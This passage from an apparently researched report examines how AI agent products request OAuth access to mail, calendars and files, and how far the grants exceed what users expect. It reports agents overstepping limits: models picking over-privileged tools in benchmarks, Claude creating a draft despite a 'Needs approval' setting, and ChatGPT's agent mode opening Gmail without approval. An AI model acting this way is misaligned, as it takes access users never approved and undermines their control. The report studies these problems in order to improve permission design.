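| See drafts, labels, the account profile and the history of changes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Start or stop notifications about the mailbox | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Read mail settings | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| See events | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Add events | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Change, move and delete events; watch for changes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
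| **Total** | **43** | **10** | **4** |

This leaves 33 unexpected operations and 39 excess ones. Only one operation, downloading attachments, is unexpected but needed.

The count misses what may be the biggest surprise. Alice expects the agent to open messages, so that operation disappears in the subtraction. But she was thinking of a few meeting requests, and the token opens every message in the account, including those that arrive later while the product still has access. The subtraction has to include the data:

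(open a message, all mail) − (open a message, this week's meeting requests) = (open a message, all other mail)

The same goes for adding events. Alice has in mind a new entry in her own calendar, not entries in other people's calendars or emails to guests.

Subtracting scope names would be much easier but would find none of this. A product would translate Alice's answer into `gmail.readonly` and `calendar.events`, the narrowest pair that allows what she described. Those are the scopes it is requesting, so the difference would be empty.

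Comparing scopes by name can also show differences that don't exist. If Alice had already approved `gmail.readonly` and the product now requested `mail.google.com`, the comparison would present all 53 operations of the second scope as new, although she had already granted 32 of them.

### Subtracting one month from another

Software can subtract "this week's mail" from "all mail" only if it can represent both. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes that each application arrange its data in a tree. A calendar's tree might divide years into months and months into days, and a permission for a year would cover every month in it. Each permission pairs a part of the tree with an action, such as read, write or create.

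The application also supplies a function that does the subtraction:

resource_difference(Need, Have) → Remaining

Need is the data that a call requires, Have is the data covered by one permission the agent holds, and Remaining is the part of Need that the permission doesn't cover. AC4A starts with all the data the call requires and subtracts the agent's permissions one by one. It allows the call only if nothing remains, and it runs this check separately for each action.

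In a calendar demonstration, the user let the agent read June 2026. When the agent then tried to read July, AC4A blocked the call because the permission did not cover any of that month. AC4A also stopped the agent from adding an event on 29 June, because the permission covered only reading.

AC4A makes this comparison between a call and a grant at run time. A product could use the same function at grant time, with the data the grant covers as Need and the data Alice expects it to cover as Have. If the grant covers her 2026 calendar and she expects the agent to see only June, the other eleven months remain, and the product should tell her about them.

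The function is allowed to overstate what permission is missing. If a call needs three items and the agent has permission for one, the function may report that all three still need permission. When AC4A is deciding whether to block a call, the worst result is that it refuses something the user had allowed. A warning with the same overstatement would list things Alice already expects, so the function would have to be more exact.

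Somebody also has to write the tree for each application and the rules that link calls to data, and AC4A relies on them being correct. If a rule lists a call as reading January when it reads until the middle of February, the subtraction will be wrong. Sharma and Grossman consider this work their system's biggest practical limitation. They demonstrated AC4A on a game and a flight booking but did not measure how often it makes mistakes.

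This kind of limit also works only if every call passes through AC4A, because anyone who used Google's token directly could still access all of Alice's mail.

### Sorting access into four cells

Once the product has the two differences, it can sort everything in the grant by whether the job needs it and whether Alice expects it.

| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Open this week's meeting requests; add events to her calendar. No action. | Open this week's other messages, such as one from her doctor; download attachments. Explain. |
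| Not needed | See her appointments. Remove. | Open older and later mail; read mail settings; change and delete events; add events to other people's calendars; email guests. Remove if possible, otherwise warn. |

For the top right cell, Alice could be told in one sentence that the agent has to open all of this week's messages to find the ones about meetings.

Removing access that she expects the agent to have can mislead her. If she thinks the agent can see her appointments when it can't, she may rely on it to notice clashes. The product should therefore tell her that it has removed this access, or ask whether she wants the agent to check for clashes. If she does, the job needs the access.

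Google also lists `calendar.app.created`, a scope for secondary calendars that the app creates. With this scope, the agent could put the meetings in a new calendar that Alice views alongside her own, but it could not change or delete her existing appointments. It could presumably still email guests. The product would still have to warn her about her older and later mail.

Leaving unneeded access in place matters more because agents don't reliably ignore it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones.

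Agents mostly chose powerful tools after ordinary ones had failed. The ordinary tools return a temporary error at first, and a careful agent would try them again. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, and after two ordinary tools had failed in 35 others.

Telling the agent how powerful its tools are helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios with eight models and added a label to every tool. The label gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. But it often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. When the researchers also instructed it to prefer the least privilege, it finished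 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither labels nor the instruction.

Both studies used models weaker than the best now available, so the rates may be out of date. Removing a permission is still the safer choice wherever the service allows it, because an agent cannot use a permission it doesn't have.

Models also have trouble with the sorting itself. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) introduced AuthBench, in which a model reads a command-line task and decides which files an agent may read, write or execute. (It is unrelated to the test set of the same name that Sharma and colleagues built for PAuth.) Across 120 tasks, a model's answer often left out permissions that the task required and granted others that it didn't. With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently.

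Splitting the decision into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might access, then checked whether each entry was justified. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful for every model tested. A product that uses a model to fill in the "needed" row could use the same two steps.

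### Tasks with several smallest grants

"Remove what the job doesn't need" assumes a single smallest grant will remain. MiniScope's solver always finds one because it adds up operations and picks the grant with the lowest total. Xu asked how often Google's and Microsoft's tables identify a single smallest grant without adding up operations.

A grant is *sufficient* if it allows every operation the task needs. A sufficient grant is *minimal* if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. A task can have several minimal grants, none of which allows everything another does. Mathematicians call such a collection an *antichain*.

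One of Xu's examples comes from BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large sets of data. Two minimal grants let an agent read information about a BigQuery project:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

A company might choose the second grant if it fears damage to its data, or the first if it fears leaks. The choice depends on which risk matters more to the company, so it can't choose from the table of operations alone.

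On Microsoft Graph, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant, depending on the type of permission. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. For Google, the share was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. Xu attributes this lower share to Google's finer scopes for each service.

Xu generated these tasks from the tables and did not observe them in use. A typical Google task consisted of all the operations on one kind of resource, but Alice's job uses one of the 37 Calendar operations and a few from Gmail. The percentages therefore describe the tables, and the share among actual jobs people give to agents could be higher or lower.

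Choosing between several minimal grants isn't always hard. Suppose a Microsoft app has to list and create records of which permissions other apps hold. It can do this with `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses where a program sends its requests), or with `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Each reaches some endpoints the other doesn't, so neither contains the other. Microsoft also rates its permissions from 1 to 4 by privilege, and it gives both of these a 4. An administrator would have no reason to prefer either based on the ratings alone, but would probably decide quickly after seeing the endpoint counts.

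To find out how often the choice is a real dilemma, Xu compared pairs of minimal grants on four measures of risk:

- the number of operations
- the number of operations that change something
- the number of services within reach
- whether the grant includes any administrative functions

At least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders in 28.7% of the Google pairs. In the two large groups of Graph pairs, the figures were 23.4% and 15.7%. In all but two of the other pairs in these groups, one grant was smaller on at least one measure and no larger on any.

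A product could therefore make most of these choices automatically and ask the person or administrator only about the rest. It would still have to account for how sensitive the data is, because none of the four measures distinguishes a medical record from a list of public holidays.

### How models choose, and what a single scale misses

An agent may have to make this choice itself when it requests access. Xu gave six models from different companies 98 sets of minimal grants and asked them to pick one from each. When Xu showed the models only the permission names, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu also showed them how many operations each grant allowed, they picked the one with the fewest 79.9% of the time.

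A second experiment added grants that were larger than necessary and told the models to choose the least additional authority. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen grant on all four measures and better on at least one.

The models always chose from a list of grants that would work. A deployed agent often has to write the request itself, and it could ask for too little or for a scope that doesn't exist. These figures therefore don't show how often agents request too much in practice.

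*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks an agent's options on one scale from 0, for looking at information such as folder names, to 4, for bulk or administrative work. In the first part of the test, a model reads a request and picks from 20 "skills", which are written packages of instructions for a type of work. It fails if it picks a skill at a higher level than the request needs, or gives no usable answer. Ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, though they would score nearly full marks on most other tests of over-privilege.

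A single scale works there because the researchers designed the skills so that every request had one correct answer. When two of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they agreed on 193. Most of the disagreements were about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones granted less access, the kind of question that Microsoft's and Google's tables often leave open. ToolPrivBench's reviewers likewise discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tools had more privilege.

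The failures in these tests are still evidence that models overreach, but some failures in the second part of FORTIS may come from strict marking. In that part, the model chooses a set of tools for a skill it has already received, and any tool outside the reference answer counts as over-privilege, even one at the same privilege level or lower. On shopping tasks, no model matched the reference answer more than 2.2% of the time, which suggests that the answer was hard to guess.

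Good results on such a scale are weaker evidence than they seem. When Xu applied Microsoft's own ratings to pairs of minimal grants, both grants had the same rating in 67.4% of the pairs in one large group and 74.4% in the other. The ratings also gave the same rating to both grants in about 61% of the pairs where one was plainly larger, so they are coarse even when the choice is easy.

Xu recommends that benchmarks report both whether the agent chose a minimal grant and how that grant scores on each of the four measures. The same applies to a product that compares grants before approval. Combining the measures into one number requires a judgment about whether a few more write operations are worse than access to many more services, and the person approving the grant never learns of that judgment.

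### Choosing what goes into a short warning

Alice won't read a list of 33 unexpected operations. The product should first merge them into a few plain capabilities, such as "change or delete your appointments", and include what her grants allow in combination. It can leave out whatever the job needs, because that gets an explanation instead. It can then rank the rest by five questions:

1. Could it do harm that Alice cannot undo?
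2. Could it send something to other people or change something of theirs?
3. Could it spend money?
4. How sensitive is the data?
5. How much data or how many accounts does it reach?

The product compares two items on the first question and moves to the next only if they tie. It answers each question for the worst thing the access allows. A fixed order still involves a choice of priorities, but anyone can see those priorities and argue with them. The table applies the rule to Alice's grant, leaving out the third question because nothing in the grant allows spending money.

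| Unexpected access | Lasting harm? | Acts on others? | Sensitivity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the text of her mail to anyone, in an invitation | Yes | Yes | High | All her mail |
| Change or delete appointments | Yes | Yes | Medium | Every calendar she can edit |
| Open older and later mail | Yes | No | High | All her mail |
| Add events to other people's calendars | No | Yes | Low | Every shared calendar she can edit |
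| Read mail settings | No | No | Low | One account |

If Alice also connected the web tool from the earlier example, the agent might be able to place orders on a saved card. Placing orders would rank third, ahead of opening older mail, because the two tie on the first two questions and only placing orders costs money.

Some evidence suggests that people care about the first four criteria. The practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more careful with requests to write or delete, and the students who tried OpenClaw worried most about the email it sent without asking. *Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices* (2015), a survey of 1,784 internet users, found that people considered financial data and video the most sensitive. According to the review *Privacy Leakage in Mobile Computing* (2014), phone users regarded text messages, email and photos as more private than their location.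 None of these studies tested warnings about agents, and the last two are more than ten years old.

The case for the fifth criterion is technical. Xu found that one minimal grant for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel reached 6 endpoints and another reached 265, but did not study whether people care about such differences.

People's concerns alone would be a poor basis for ranking. *Catering to Your Concerns* (2018) collected the permission settings of 36 phone users and concluded that most of them overlooked the risks of calendar access. The study measured concern by how often people had changed a setting, so the result might partly reflect how few apps ask for the calendar. If the conclusion is right, a product that ranked by concern would drop the warning about deleted appointments because people had never thought about the risk.

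Google's risk classes aren't a substitute either. The list in Google's *Restricted Scopes* includes `gmail.metadata` but not `gmail.send`, so a ranking based on it would treat reading the subject lines of Alice's mail as more serious than emailing her contacts in her name.

Ratings from a panel could help fill in the answers. *Tyche* (2018), a permission system for smart homes, divides individual operations into three levels based on risk ratings from 400 people. Raters can also agree reasonably well about the tools that agents use. When an independent rater repeated part of the scoring for Parkinson and colleagues, 88% of the scores were within two points of the originals on the ten-point scale. But two points is a generous margin, so a few broad levels may be more trustworthy than exact scores.

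The order of the five questions and the decision to assume the worst case are both matters of judgement. A family might put money first, and a hospital sensitive data. The rule also ignores likelihood. Alice's agent is probably far more likely to open an old message during a search than to send her mail to a stranger, yet sending mail to a stranger ranks higher in the table. A company with good records of what its agents had done wrong could use them to adjust the order.

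## What agent products show at the moment of approval

A product could show Alice's ranked list on its own page, just before it sends her to Google's consent screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found three widely used kinds of control, each present in at least 14 systems: policies set in advance, approval while the agent works, and settings for what the agent can reach. But in ChatGPT and Claude, people come across most of these controls only after connecting an account.

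### Connecting a Google account

To connect her mail to ChatGPT, Alice selects Gmail from a list of apps and is sent to Google's consent screen. Google lets her approve permissions one at a time, but ChatGPT does not accept a partial approval. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, updated in late August 2026, anyone who leaves out a permission sees a message that ChatGPT needs all of them, and OpenAI advises going back and pressing "Select all". Alice can connect Gmail without Calendar, but she can't let ChatGPT read her mail without also giving it permission to change it.

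Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that the permission ChatGPT requests for Gmail and Calendar "goes well beyond reading". Since 28 August, users have also been able to connect several Google accounts at once. If Alice connects her personal and work accounts, the agent can read from one and write to the other in the same conversation.

The steps for Claude are similar. Anthropic's set-up guide, as of 2 December 2026, tells the user to review a connector's description and capabilities, press "Connect", follow the service's prompts and then adjust the settings. It warns that the user is letting Claude access and "potentially modify" data. For Gmail, Google's screen also mentions permission to send email. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, as of 27 November 2026, says that Claude by default asks before sending anything, except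 in a mode called Auto. Because that explanation is in a help article, Alice may see "send" on Google's screen without ever reading the explanation.

After the user connects an account, Claude has a settings page that lists the connector's tools and lets the user set each one to run freely, ask first or stay blocked. Rentman, which makes software for managing equipment and crews, counts 55 tools on the page for its connector. Of all the lists the two products offer, the one on the settings page comes closest to showing single operations, but the user sees it after granting access. Hartherz (2026), in *Claude*, a guide for developers dated 27 July, warns that connecting a service gives Claude "full permissions", then shows how to block the tools that write or delete.

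A careful reader of the help pages can still underestimate the grant. On 29 October 2026, Anthropic said the Gmail connector could see details about an attachment but not its contents. By 27 November, Claude could open attachments of up to about 12 MB. The main Gmail scopes that let a program read message text also let it download attachments, so the October grant allowed this before Anthropic added the feature.

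Administrators sometimes have even less choice. Claude Tag lets employees call on Claude in shared channels. When a company adds Google to it, the form lists the Google addresses that the connector can reach, but "there are no scopes to choose", according to Anthropic. Anyone in a channel where the connector is on can then ask Claude to read whatever the connected account can access. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate Google account, which has no access until somebody shares particular folders and calendars with it.

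For ChatGPT, OpenAI tells administrators to review the Google scopes their organisation has approved. Different people may manage the Google accounts and ChatGPT, so one administrator may look at the scopes while another looks at the agent's settings.

### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Michael and Roesner compared products like these with what researchers have proposed. They reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let permissions differ from user to user. They sorted the systems by how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into rules, and how it enforces those rules. In five, the user states no policy, and a model predicts one from the request or its context. Six take rules in plain language, and others offer fixed choices or require something closer to programming.

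Three aims recur in the proposals. Twelve systems try to save the user work, eleven express their policies in a formal language, and twelve enforce policies without relying on a model's judgement. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims, but they list FORGE under each one. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

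Between late May and early June 2026, the researchers tested five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Cowork and Codex are desktop agents that work with local files. The researchers opened new accounts and granted access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They had the agents repeat tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each setting. They then withdrew the permission and checked whether access had stopped.

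The most troubling result was that Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser's log also marked the call as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and told Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm because nothing leaves the mailbox, but the user had chosen to be asked, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

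Later guides describe something similar as a feature. Hartherz noted in July that "Needs approval" counts as permission when Claude is in Auto mode. An undated training course, *2.2 Modes and Governance*, shows how the setting for a connector combines with the mode for the conversation:

| Mode | "Always allow" | "Needs approval" | "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude acts | Claude asks | Claude cannot act |
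| Auto | Claude reads freely and decides for itself about writing and deleting | Claude decides for itself | Claude cannot act |
| Skip | Claude acts | Claude acts | Claude cannot act |

Only one of the three modes guarantees that the user will be asked before a tool set to "Needs approval" runs. The 29 October version of Anthropic's article on the Google connectors did not mention the Auto exception. The 27 November version does, and it warns that the automated check "can miss risky actions". It advises people who want to decide for themselves to use Manual mode or, where available, the stricter "Always ask" setting that Anthropic has added. It is unclear whether the Auto exception fully explains what Michael and Roesner saw, because they found no way to switch the behaviour off.

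In Claude Cowork, they could not withdraw a folder permission from within the app. A new session started without the permission, but an old one still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only ways to end the access permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, if it had any, or to uninstall the app. As of 8 November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends giving Claude a dedicated working folder but doesn't explain how to disconnect one. It also describes a prompt that appears in every mode before Claude permanently deletes a file.

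Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on the individual paid plans have run on Anthropic's servers. Claude reaches the connected folders through the desktop app while the app is open, and any file Claude opens goes to those servers for processing. Someone who thinks of Cowork as a program on their own computer might not expect that.

Codex disclosed automated review more clearly. A labelled switch, off by default, let a model approve actions, and the user could turn it off again at any time. The switch covered every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have a model review file edits while personally approving emails.

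At the other extreme, ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance, but OpenAI has since added one. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, updated in late August 2026, lists settings to ask every time, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow everything, though not every account or app offers all four. ChatGPT also refused the researchers' request to send a harmless email worded like a prompt injection, citing OpenAI's safety checks.

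ChatGPT's agent mode, which gives it a remote browser, had no permission settings. ChatGPT used this mode to open Gmail without the approval it needed in chat mode. Browser agents can ask for approval, however. Anthropic describes a prompt in its own browser agent that lets the user allow a single action or all further actions on that site.

The researchers tested products from two companies and could observe them only from outside. Their findings on Codex and agent mode date from June, so they may no longer hold.

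### Settings that restrict less than they seem to

Zhang and Wang presented a survey of 18 commercial web agents at the CHI conference in April 2026. Michael and Roesner summarise three of its findings: permissions were too coarse, options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive, and the permissions that took effect in the system were broader than those users had selected while working with the agent.

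Such a mismatch can arise if Alice approves a Google scope that includes sending mail, then blocks the sending tool in the agent's settings, because the token still permits sending. OpenAI states in its help pages that changing an app's permission in ChatGPT does not revoke access the user has already granted at the provider. To revoke that access, the user has to disconnect the account.

A block set in one program may not apply in another that uses the same connection. According to Hartherz, blocks set on Claude's website also apply in the desktop app, but Claude Code in the terminal "does not know about them". As of July 2026, a person could therefore block every tool that deletes tickets, then start Claude Code with the same connector, and the agent could still delete tickets.

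The vendors describe other exceptions of this kind:

- In a ChatGPT workspace, a limit on what the agent may do in a live app does not necessarily cover information already synced from that app.
- An administrator can restrict the internet addresses that Cowork may contact, but as of 27 November 2026, Anthropic exempts web search, MCP servers and the Chrome extension from the restriction.
- When Claude controls a person's screen, it asks before using each application. If it clicks a link that opens a second application, that one opens too, even without permission.

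Each exception has an understandable technical cause and is documented. But the settings' names don't indicate these exceptions, so people will probably assume that a setting covers every way to access the data.

### The products on five points

The table compares three kinds of grant. It is based on the vendors' documentation from August to December 2026 and, for Cowork, also on Michael and Roesner's tests.

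| | ChatGPT with Google apps | Claude with Google connectors | Claude Cowork with a folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person see operations or broad labels? | Google's permission labels | Google's permission labels, then a list of tools after connecting | A folder, with a separate prompt before permanent deletion |
| Can the person refuse parts? | Whole apps only | Single tools, after connecting | Other folders, and each permanent deletion |
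| Does the product give reasons? | None described for individual permissions | For sending mail, in a help article | None described |
| Does it state how long access lasts? | No end date described | No end date described | The warning was misleading |
| Does it mark access beyond the task? | No such mark described | No such mark described | No such mark described |

The misleading warning in the fourth row appeared when Cowork asked to delete files. It suggested that the permission would end when the user began a new task, but the old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user went back to that task.

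Other companies do better on individual points. Mistral AI's undated documentation lists each Google scope its assistant requests and what the assistant uses it for. The listed uses for `gmail.readonly` are searching mail, reading messages, and listing drafts and labels. Alice would learn why the assistant requests the scope, but not that the scope also covers her mail settings. A list of uses describes what the company plans to do, which can be much less than the grant allows.

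xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar*, also undated, describes a connection to its Grok assistant that starts with read-only access to mail. An organisation can then add permission to write and send in stages. Alice's job needs nothing beyond the first stage for Gmail, so this design would remove the excess instead of explaining it.

None of the documentation describes a product that compares a grant with the person's task. ChatGPT's risk levels come closest, but they depend on the type of action. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an invitation, editing a record and making a purchase. ChatGPT could therefore ask Alice both before creating the event she requested and before deleting one she never mentioned. The risk levels affect only when ChatGPT asks during the work, and they don't change the Google permissions behind the connection.

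### Why vendors ask for so much at once

Agent companies, like other developers, have a reason to ask for every permission at the start, because a missing one breaks a feature. With an agent, the failure might come weeks later, when Alice no longer remembers what she refused. OpenAI can ensure that all of a connected app's features work by insisting on every permission.

Interruptions are the other concern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in that product, and argues that many must be clicking by reflex. At business customers that adopted Auto mode, its users also completed about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* dates the change to 14 August 2026. As of 27 November, Anthropic was also making "Automatically approve"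 the default for Cowork on its Team plans, though employees still had to approve a connector's write tools for each task unless an owner had lifted that rule.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, and the people who chose Auto mode may have been more productive to begin with. The argument is also about prompts that appear dozens of times a day, but Alice connects her mail only once, and a fuller explanation at that point might take her a minute to read.

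The agent company can also point out that it doesn't write the consent screen. Google writes it for every app that uses Google accounts, so Anthropic can't add a note beside the word "send" saying that Claude will ask first. Other sources of information about an app also have gaps. Most of the Microsoft 365 apps that Longo and colleagues collected lacked either a usable description or a list of permissions.

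But the agent company chooses which scopes to request, writes the page people see before Google's, and decides whether to accept a partial approval. OpenAI could let Alice connect her mail for reading only without any change to Google's wording.

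## Ways of showing unexpected access before approval

Once an agent company has ranked the unexpected parts of Alice's grant, it has to decide how to show them to her. It could mark the permissions her job doesn't need, show her some of the data the agent could reach, describe the consequences in words, or offer a smaller grant beside the larger one. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with phone and web apps. Marking made no measurable difference in the one experiment that tested it by itself.

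### Marked permissions, data samples and inferences

That experiment comes from *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (Harkous, Rahman and colleagues, 2016), which studied apps that connect to Google Drive. The researchers first looked for unnecessary permissions. In May 2015 they picked 100 featured apps at random from the Chrome Web Store, connected each one to a test account, and compared the permissions it requested with those its advertised functions required. A PDF converter that handles one file at a time, for example, needs access only to that file. They judged that 64 of the 100 apps requested more than they needed, and all 64 requested access to every file in the account. For 48 apps, an existing Google permission for individually chosen files could have replaced the broad one.

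They then recruited 210 people, mainly through a university mailing list. Each person signed in with their own Google account and saw one of four permission screens for a series of apps.

| Screen | What it showed | People | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A copy of Google's permission list | 55 | 0.39 |
| Marked | The permissions, with unneeded ones set apart | 50 | 0.42 |
| Data samples | The marked list and one item from the person's Drive, such as a photo, a passage of text or a collaborator's name | 54 | 0.226 |
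| Inferences | The marked list and one conclusion drawn from the person's files, such as who they work with most | 51 | 0.161 |

Acceptance is the share of decisions in which people chose "I'm OK with these permissions" over "Permissions are too invasive". The small difference between the first two screens could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77), though a modest effect is still possible with groups of about 50. Acceptance was much lower on both screens with personal data, and lower with inferences than with samples (p = 0.004).

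Some inferences lowered acceptance much more than others. Acceptance fell to 0.08 when the screen showed the faces that appeared most often in someone's photos, along with the things around them, but only to 0.21 when it showed a random photo. For text, a list of topics lowered acceptance no more than an excerpt did. The most effective inferences all concerned the person's relationships with other people. If that holds for mail, a line about whom Alice writes to most, and about what, would affect her more than a random message.

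The participants in this experiment had volunteered for a tool that promised to protect their privacy, so they were probably more alert than most people. But they were also willing to give the researchers full access to their Drive, which very private people would not do. They did not need or install the apps, and the researchers had removed the ratings and reviews that people normally rely on.

The choice of measure is a bigger problem, because a screen that frightened people into refusing everything would have scored best. Every app in the experiment requested something it didn't need, so the results can't show whether the inferences would also have deterred people from accepting apps that request only what they need. The researchers also didn't test what people believed an app could do after seeing the screen. Alice might understand her grant perfectly and still accept it, and this experiment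 would count that as a failure.

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-way comparison for agents. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* recorded people's decisions about agents but did not compare ways of showing unexpected access.

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment, which was about phones. The researchers asked 465 people how comfortable they would be sharing their photos, calendar, contacts and location with a social media company. The participants then installed an app that collected some of this data, and language models drew five inferences about each person. In one case, a model inferred a possible pregnancy from a calendar entry for an ultrasound. When the researchers asked again, comfort had fallen for all four kinds of data, most for photos. Just over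 half of the participants said they would change how they granted permissions. The study had no comparison group, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Participants rated about 31% of the inferences as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. They were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. An approval screen that showed Alice a false inference about herself might alarm her and drive her away without teaching her anything about the grant.

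People may also react less strongly when they already trust the product. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own chat histories. On average, participants felt more curiosity than distress. They were fairly comfortable with the provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. Alice might accept what her usual assistant could infer from her mail, but refuse access to an unknown PDF converter that could infer the same thing.

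Showing samples or inferences requires someone to read Alice's data before she has approved anything. Google could do this because it already stores her mail, but the agent company can't. Radway and colleagues suggest drawing the inferences on the person's own device, but their system used a university's servers. It took almost three minutes per person, which is far too long for an approval page.

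### A smaller grant beside the larger one

Participants in the Drive experiment could only accept or refuse each app's permissions as a whole. *OAuthHub* lets people approve narrower access. It is a program on the person's own phone or computer that collects data from Google under the usual broad permission, filters it there, and passes on only what the app has declared it needs. In one example, Uber wants the dates of a customer's flights, but Gmail has no permission narrower than reading all mail. OAuthHub fetches the messages, finds the flight confirmations, and sends Uber only the dates.

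Its approval screen has three layers: a summary, a description of each filtering step, and a preview of the actual data the app would receive. Software writes the descriptions from the filtering steps, so they don't depend on the developer's account.

The researchers tested the idea in an online survey of about 100 people. For each of three apps, each participant saw either the ordinary request or the narrowed one, answered a question about what it allowed, and rated how likely they were to grant it.

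| App and data | Understood ordinary request | Understood narrowed request | Fall in likely refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, calendar | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Uber, mail | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| Notability, files | 91% | 96% | 78% |

For Zoom, the share of people unlikely to grant access dropped from 42.5% to 12.0% with the smaller request. People understood both kinds of request about equally well, so they preferred the smaller one because of its size, not because its wording was clearer. The approvals were hypothetical, and no participant saw an app's two requests side by side, so the survey doesn't show which one people would choose if offered both.

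A program like this could limit Alice's agent to this week's mail, which no Gmail scope can do. But it works only while her device is online, so an agent running overnight on a company's servers would have to wait for her to open her laptop. The program also holds the broad token, so she would have to trust the program with it instead of the agent.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows alternatives side by side, although it asks at run time. When an agent tries to search a file, for example, the person can allow access to that file, its folder or a larger part of the project. If a later action goes beyond the chosen limit, the system asks again. Sixteen people tried both this system and an ordinary prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". With the system, they gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% with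 the ordinary prompt, and felt more confident that they knew how far each permission reached.

Lasting permission for one folder is much safer than lasting permission for all files, so the higher figure is good news. But the study was small and did not report how often people chose the smallest option that would have worked. The same kind of list could appear when people grant access, and Xu also advises showing them the alternatives when a task has several smallest grants.

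### Letting the choice of an item be the grant

A *file picker* removes most of the need to explain permissions. Harkous and colleagues describe Google's version, in which an app with the permission for individually chosen files can't browse the person's Drive. When the app needs a file, it opens a window that Google controls, and it gets access to the file the person selects there. Someone who wants a report summarised has to choose the report anyway, so the approval adds no extra step and there is no list of permissions to misread.

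The picker is better at limiting which files an app can access than what the app can do with them. Google describes the permission as "View and manage", so an app that receives a report to summarise can also change it. Developers can also undo the picker's benefit by requesting broader access. Of the 41 apps in the review that requested this permission, 16 also requested access to the whole Drive.

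Pickers suit jobs where the person knows which items matter. Alice doesn't know which ones matter, because the agent's job is to find the meeting requests. She could pick them out herself and give them to the agent, but that would mean doing half the work.

*Rich Authorization Requests*, an extension of OAuth, lets an app request specific actions on specific resources instead of a broad scope. A request for Alice's task could cover reading messages that arrived between 30 November and 4 December and creating events on her main calendar, without making her choose each message. The approval screen could then be short and still accurate, because little unexpected access would be left to show.

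In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, 2026), Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a similar case. Emily, an employee, asks an assistant for permission to view one dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single permitted action, and accepts one matching request. A request for another dashboard needs a new confirmation. Vuppala warns that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can press the button itself, which an agent in Alice's signed-in browser might be able to do. For risky requests, Vuppala recommends requiring something the agent can't supply, such as a tap on a passkey.

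The obstacle is getting services to support these narrower requests. An app can't ask for only "this week's messages" until Google defines and enforces that kind of request, and Google would have to keep older apps working in the meantime. *OAuthHub* filters data on the person's device because changes like this are so hard to get from the services.

### Consequences and reasons in words

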